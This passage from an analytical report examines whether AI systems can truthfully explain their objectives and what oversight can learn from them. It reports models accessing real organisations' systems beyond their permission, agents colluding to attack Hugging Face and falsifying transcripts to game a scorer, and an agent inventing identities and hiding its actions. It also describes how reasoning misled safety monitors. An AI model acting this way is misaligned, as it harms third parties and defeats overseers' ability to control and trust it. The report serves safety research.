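1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The true failure rate could still be as high as 26% with 10 models, or about 5% with 56, the number in AuditBench.

Even a large test would cover only objectives that researchers could confirm by other means. Smith and Chughtai (2025) report a common argument that a sufficiently capable scheming model would behave almost exactly like an honest one. Researchers would probably never include such a model in the test, because they would have concluded that it had nothing to disclose.

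## Could people understand a true answer?

Even if honesty training worked perfectly and a system gave a true account of its objective, its developers might not understand that account. The Alignment Research Center encountered this problem in the vault example, where an honest reporter had to translate a predictor's concepts into human terms.

A true account might be too long to understand. A network's weights describe exactly what it will do, but nobody could learn its objective by reading billions of numbers. The account might also depend on concepts that people lack. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move that surprised him and the commentators. A longer commentary in ordinary Go terms might not have explained that move. The system could simplify its account, but that would leave something out. "It will sacrifice pieces for a better position"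 may be a true description of a chess program, but an opponent who hears it still can't tell when the program will give up a piece.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the deeper layers, where it matters most. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%.

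Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. AlphaZero's final objective was never in doubt, since it plays to win. The researchers wanted the reasons behind its plans. Before each move AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, so they compared the activations along the line it preferred (z⁺) with those along a line it rated lower (z⁻). In simplified form, they looked for a list of numbers v, mostly zeros, such that:

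v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every position t in the line

Such a v stands for something that the preferred plan has more of at every step. Many of these lists would be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the researchers filtered them. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions, and kept the concept only if that version improved on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining v from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

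Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that with so few players this is only a proof of concept. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and the players may have simply learned to look for strange moves. Some of the concepts that were filtered out may have been too hard to teach, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

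One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to put into words. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero, playing White, first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better only because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, and White would be losing if the pawn hadn't moved. Schut and colleagues can explain this line move by move, but they admit that it isn't clear what it shares with the other puzzles for the same concept. They describe another concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify.

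The players therefore learned something nobody could state. An overseer might likewise learn to predict a system from well-chosen examples, like the drives selected to convey the priorities of Huang's simulated car. But even after their lessons, the best chess players in the world gave different answers from AlphaZero's on more than half the puzzles. Few overseers will know a system's field as well as a world champion knows chess.

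### Giving a model's concepts new names

If no existing word fits a concept, people can coin one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs new words, both for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. They accept that a long enough description in existing words might do instead, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". They also think that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, although while machines were catching up with people, it was plausible that larger models would come to share human concepts.

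Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add such words. They added a new word to the vocabulary of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and trained the numbers representing that word without changing any of the model's weights. The training data paired requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" with, for instance, one-sentence replies. Afterwards the model gave short replies when the word appeared. It could also describe the word without having been trained on a description. It described a word trained on wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

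To check a description, the researchers put it in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect survived:

Share reproduced = (result with description − ordinary result) / (result in training examples − ordinary result)

When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the one-sentence word, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though the suggestion had looked like a mistake. That is 65% of the drop needed to match the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. An auditor who read "lack" in a model's account of itself would have no reason to think it meant brevity.

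Across seven concepts, longer descriptions reproduced 83% of the effect on average, and the best single synonyms 39%. But a description can pass this test and still mislead a reader about what the word meant, as the one for wrong answers did. It reproduced 127% of the effect, partly by telling the model to reply with random words and spelling mistakes. Most of the concepts, such as flattery and brevity, were also already familiar to people. The method has not yet been shown to make an alien concept understandable, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that referring to a concept is different from understanding it.

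*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that the model do more of the teaching. Over a conversation, the model would track what the user knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the user understand it better. Good human teachers do the same, and it could help a lot with accounts that are long or unfamiliar. But this tracking would also give the model a detailed idea of what the user would fail to notice, which is what the human simulator in the vault example relied on. The proposal is therefore better suited to a system already known to be honest than to one under suspicion.

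### Training answers that a weaker judge can check

Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding right answers does not ensure that an outside reader can reach the same answer from the model's reasoning.

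Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, a much smaller model that judges them. A prompt tells the prover to convince the verifier with either correct solutions (the "helpful" role) or wrong ones (the "sneaky" role). In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions from earlier rounds to distinguish correct ones from wrong ones, and then the prover trains against the verifier.

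The reward that worked best compared several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four of the helpful prover's solutions scores of 3, 2, −1 and −4, which average 0. If the first is correct, it earns 3. If the second is wrong, it loses 2. The other two each lose 1 for being less convincing than average, whether or not they are correct. A convincing mistake is therefore penalized more than an unconvincing one, and a correct solution earns a reward only if it scores above average.

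Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably, so making solutions clear to a small model had also made them clearer to people. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although that result comes from a pilot with design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier and prover had equal computing power, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

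Making solutions more readable reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their tests, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained the older way scored 22.3%. The models were small, and no people judged the results.

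The translator has a weakness when used to explain objectives. Kim and Lee call it faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it gives entirely different reasons. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that legibility concerns whether a reader can check a solution, not how the model arrived at it. Both methods also need problems with known answers. A developer could use them to get readable arguments about code or mathematics, but would have to hope that the readability carried over to a model's account of itself.

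### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation that is easy to read can still make people worse at judging an AI's answer. In a controlled study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged AI answers they could not verify. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Only a "dual" explanation, apparently one that argues both for and against the answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

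Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an AI-written explanation accepted more answers than people who had only the source document. They didn't trust the explanation any more than the document, but they trusted the AI more. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only the AI's prediction did better than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

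The best counter-evidence comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Support | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

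These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5. People with explanations were therefore more accurate than both the AI and the people without explanations, but they were still wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the AI's recommendation, which would account for much of this disagreement. An LSAT question contains everything people need to check an argument about it, whereas participants in the false-trust study had nothing to check against. The principle also fits a meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

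These studies all concern single decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* allows that a faithful explanation may still help people debug a system or predict how it will behave in other situations, which is closer to what an auditor does. But an auditor often has little to check a model's account of its objective against, and is in much the same position as the participants who became more trusting without becoming more accurate.

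### Knowing only whether an objective is acceptable

An optimist can reply that overseers only need to know whether an objective is acceptable, which doesn't require understanding it in full. People can be confident that AlphaZero is trying only to win at chess without following its plans. Similarly, a system's objective might involve thousands of details or unfamiliar concepts but have effects on people, money and files that are easy to describe.

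Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give this reply some mathematical support. They show how a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking small parts of it, without seeing inside the model or following its whole argument. One of their examples is a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random and checks each against fixed records. If k of the J requirements are violated and the organiser makes no mistakes, the chance that a bad schedule survives n checks is:

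(1 − k / J)ⁿ

If 20 of the 200 requirements are violated, 29 checks bring the chance of missing every violation below 5%. With only one violation it would take 598 checks, so the organiser would do better to go through the whole list once. The organiser may also mistake a satisfied requirement for a violated one. If this happens in 2% of checks, they have only a 56% chance (0.98²⁹) of accepting a perfect schedule after 29 checks, because they reject it after a single failure.

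Local checks therefore work well when a false claim would be wrong in many places. An objective that is harmful only in rare circumstances resembles the schedule with one conflict, except that nobody has a complete list of circumstances to check. Zhang and colleagues also require that the claim have a definite truth value and that each check have a known chance of exposing a falsehood. "This assistant never edits tests to make them pass" might qualify within a fixed set of projects, but "This assistant's objective is acceptable" does not qualify until somebody specifies what would make the objective unacceptable.

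The optimistic reply is strongest when an answer is merely long, because most of the detail is irrelevant to whether the objective is safe. Unfamiliar concepts are harder, but people may still be able to judge an objective by its consequences if they can get true answers about those. Simplification is the most dangerous case. A coding assistant might truthfully report that it tries to produce working software but leave out that it edits the tests when a bug is hard enough. That exception could be a tiny part of a full description and still be the only part the developers needed to hear. To know that it was worth mentioning, the assistant would need to understand well what its developers would object to.

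## What oversight does with these explanations

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, which of its actions to block and what to change after something goes wrong, even though models can't yet explain themselves reliably. These decisions depend partly on what developers think the model is trying to do. If an agent deletes a customer's records because it misunderstood which records its task covered, clearer instructions may be enough. If it knew the records were off limits and deleted them anyway to finish the task, the developer probably has to change the training. If it also hid the deletion, the developer has to doubt the agent's logs and earlier test results too.

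Investigators had to make this kind of judgement in the summer of 2026, after models being tested for hacking ability acted against real companies and people.

### Audits before release

Developers report their audits in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, behaviour and risks. Anthropic uses an automated auditor, a model that stages situations and tries to provoke misconduct, and includes the results in every system card. Researchers can then read the audited model's written reasoning, question it or examine its activations to find out why it misbehaved. They mostly find tendencies, and how often these appear, rather than a single objective. According to one system card, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then argued itself into doing it in a simulated business.

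Anthropic had therefore seen its models reason their way past a rule before the summer's incidents, but its audits had not shown how serious the consequences could be. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task with no permitted solution.

Audits also influence which version of a model a company releases. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One version's training included exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other version, trained without these exercises, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The test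 scores showed roughly how often each version misbehaved in the situations tested, but not that one version might be much less willing to give up.

Companies also differ in how much their safety arguments depend on a model's aims. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a disaster from "control" arguments, which hold that safeguards would stop it even if it tried. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports rely heavily on control arguments. They examine nine pathways to catastrophic harm and conclude that monitoring and other safeguards give meaningful but incomplete assurance against each. OpenAI relies on Astra's alignment as the main protection, which requires better evidence about what the model is trying to do.

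### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Because the models often described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning, Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

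In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment that also disclosed a fourth incident. The company regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Investigators had since read the model's written reasoning, paused transcripts to ask it questions, examined its activations, and edited transcripts before rerunning the model from the point of the edit.

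Rerunning the model was the most direct way to test whether it had misunderstood. If a model attacks a target only because it thinks the target is simulated, it should stop when given stronger evidence that the target is real.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | Effect of evidence that the target was real | What reliably stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated | It often admitted the possibility, but acted about as often | A direct statement that it had reached the public internet |
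| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet | It backed off in 5.5% of reruns, compared with none when the evidence looked fake | A statement inserted into its reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was real, but part of the exercise | No meaningful effect | An instruction that prohibited access |

At one decision point, evidence that a system was real raised the share of Mythos 5's reasoning that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns, much as before. Even when told directly that the system was real, it abandoned only its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

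Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence. When separate copies of the model saw each piece on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised only about 1% as such in its reasoning. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

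Opus 4.7's behaviour is closer to a careless misunderstanding. It usually said that it had permission, and a notice denying permission reduced how often it acted from about 69% to 23%. While working, it had seldom considered who had granted that permission. When investigators asked, it admitted every time that its actions were not authorised.

The research model is harder to judge. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it recognised a real company. The reruns suggest that it stopped partly by luck. If every ten actions had given it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions (1 − 0.945⁴⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is more likely.

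### Whether the models knew better

Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that a model tried to hide what it had done. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it usually went back to saying it was certain that everything was simulated.

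Readings of the model's activations weakly supported the same conclusion. These came from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words. At 234 actions, the model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, but at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. In 4% of the follow-up answers that described the model's actions as harmless, the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. But a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" might only describe the text the model was writing, since that text was an argument for continuing. Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can identify a state without explaining it applies here.

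Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But both require the model to know why it acted and to report it honestly, and it was unclear whether the model did either. The reruns did not depend on the model's account of itself, although edited transcripts and simulated responses can produce unrepresentative behaviour. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

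The same reasoning would also have misled a monitor. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote about the harm, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions. Developers would therefore do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

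### What OpenAI's agents were after

The largest of the summer's incidents involved agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they learned in six days from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

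AI agents labeled the motives of 100 participants that joined at the busiest time. A participant could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the program that would score their work, or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to find a way to make the program pass their work anyway.

The agents' wish for a passing score explains much of this, but not all of it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that only others could use, and described this as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. That may be the reason, but METR could not pursue it under the terms of the inquiry.

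Misunderstanding doesn't explain the attack well. Agents often wrote that it was outside their task, and METR saw no case in which an agent decided that it was permitted. One agent acknowledged that it was outside the task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally limited what they did because of ethical doubts, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

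Unlike the models in Anthropic's incidents, these agents worked on concealing their actions. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained falsified records of commands. All the falsified records that METR found were small tests. In their reasoning, the agents said they wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check their transcripts for cheating. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, although a few agents gave harmful submissions innocent-sounding descriptions that people at Hugging Face might have read.

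Investigators usually trust a record of a model's actions more than the model's account of its reasons. Here agents had altered some of the action records but apparently not their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. METR could therefore learn a good deal about the agents' motives from their reasoning, but a future model might have more incentive and more ability to disguise its own.

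METR's conclusions have other weaknesses. About 95% of the agents came from one internal model that OpenAI had deactivated and METR could not question. OpenAI also chose the period under review, and the inquiry covered only seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. Because the transcripts were long, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and instances of that model had taken part in the attack. Sol's analysis sometimes reflected the point of view of the agent under review and played down deception. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. The researchers also had no time to check the motive labels carefully.

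METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that the agents' underlying "motives" would be a central question. The August inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. An overseer would need answers to both questions before using an explanation of one incident to predict the next.

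### Deception without an instruction to deceive

UK AISI had its own incident in July, during a hacking exercise with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to approve harmful code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

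Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the Institute attributes the deception to the agent's persistence with a difficult task. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible, but this doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. The Institute could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional.

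Anthropic's assessment did not cover this incident, in which Mythos 5 concealed its actions when doing so helped with the task. An auditor who had read only that assessment might have concluded that the model acts recklessly but openly. The statement "It does not conceal its actions" accurately described several transcripts but was a poor prediction of how the model would behave in others.

### How the evidence may weaken

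The investigators could read the agents' reasoning and most of their messages because both were in text. In the Institute's report on oversight, published two months before the incidents, Taylor and four co-authors warn that this may not last. They interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. These affect four sources of evidence: activations, written reasoning, actions, and communication between agents. For example, future systems might store memories as lists of numbers instead of notes, or keep changing their weights between sessions, so the model an auditor tested would no longer be the one in use.

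The report rates how likely the main problems are to arise before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning a 55–75% chance. Several may make one another worse. UK AISI warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. The report recommends that developers measure and publish such changes, design systems so that people can still inspect them, and invest in other methods before they need them. Taylor also observes that written reasoning is among the most persuasive evidence for getting decision-makers to act. Losing it could delay a response even when other signs of trouble remain.

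OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, raised similar concerns in his essay *An Alien Mind* in September, a few days after the company released Astra. He recalls that research results in 2023 convinced him that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive in his lifetime. According to Park (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment*, Pachocki argues that monitoring written reasoning is failing and calls for voluntary slowdowns. He also distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment and cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence of the gap between them. The attack fits that distinction fairly well, since the agents pursued the score they were set to earn and disregarded limits they knew about.

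According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. If monitoring weakens, those people will have less evidence for each decision. Slower scaling would give researchers time to develop replacements for that monitoring, but it would help much less if competitors continued at full speed. Anthropic supports coordinating the pace of development in a way others can verify, partly to allow time for safety research.

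### What developers have to report

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time it goes on the market. The report must describe the model's capabilities and tendencies, state how the developer intends it to behave, and justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. The risks they must assess include loss of control. After a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send a first report within five days. They must also analyse the root cause, including what contributed to the model's harmful outputs.

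California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. To apply that definition, somebody has to judge what the model was doing and why. It isn't obvious whether falsifying a transcript to fool an automated scorer would qualify.

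Both sets of rules require developers to state what they intend and what their tests found, but neither requires them to identify a model's learned objective. A model like the CoinRun agent, which learned to go right instead of fetching the coin, could meet these requirements if nobody moved the coin during testing.

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutiny. It describes the summer of 2026 as the one in which AI "turned guilty". The word "guilty" fits because the law often treats accidents, reckless acts and deliberate acts differently, and the investigators were trying to draw the same distinctions. Their findings also matter for judging the people responsible, since a company that had seen its model reason its way past rules in earlier tests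 is harder to excuse than one that had no warning. If the reasoning were unreadable, the company could more plausibly say it had not known.

The law could avoid some of this difficulty by making developers pay for any harm their systems cause, whatever the systems were trying to do. That would compensate victims and give developers a reason to be careful. But it would not help a regulator determine whether a model that had caused an accident was safe to put back into use.

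### How much an overseer needs to know

Some experts think overseers don't need to know a system's aims as long as they test its behavior and limit what it can do. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) defines control, following management research, as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", none of which requires an explanation from the system. The experts the Institute interviewed disagreed about whether such measures will be enough to prevent harm, and whether staged opportunities to misbehave reveal anything meaningful about a model.

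The summer's incidents give the first group considerable support. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new monitors that stop a run when a model probes its boundaries, and in later tests the monitors reliably caught this behaviour. A human reviewer's ordinary caution was enough in the Institute's case.

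But another of Anthropic's safeguards, which judges each proposed action, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. The research model's actions looked like a normal hacking exercise. They were harmful because the targets belonged to somebody else, which was hard to tell from the transcript. Taylor therefore treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum safeguard that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating.

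The other group mainly argues that when a system can recognise tests, its conduct in them may be uninformative. Overseers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects a test, and models can suspect one without saying so. The opposite problem appeared over the summer. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. They might be harmless in real use, or they might mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Overseers can't tell which from the models' conduct in the simulations.

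A rough calculation shows where the two groups differ. Let N be the number of tasks a system performs, a the share in which it attempts something harmful, and m the share of attempts that the safeguards miss:

Harmful actions that get through = N × a × m

If a system performs a million tasks and its safeguards miss 2% of harmful attempts, fewer than one harmful action gets through on average only if the system attempts harm in fewer than 1 in 20,000 tasks. To show this with 95% confidence from conduct alone, a developer would need about 60,000 tasks without a single attempt, and the system would have to behave in those tasks as it would in real use.

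Those who rely on control would try to make N and m so small that a hardly matters. They would accept a demonstration that safeguards hold against a capable model trying its best to defeat them, together with strict limits on access and human approval for irreversible actions. The others think this is enough only while the safeguards can stop whatever the system might try. After that, they would want evidence about a itself, in the form of an account of the system's aims that doesn't rely only on what the system says and that correctly predicts its behaviour in new situations, including some it believes are real. The reruns of the Mythos 5 transcript are a small example of such evidence, but Anthropic obtained them only after the harm had occurred.

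Companies also lose more by limiting agents' access as they give agents more important work. OpenAI's agents now handle much of the troubleshooting that its research teams used to do, according to Fortune, and an agent can't help with research it isn't allowed to access. For now, people still see much of what these agents do. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully over four to eight hours.
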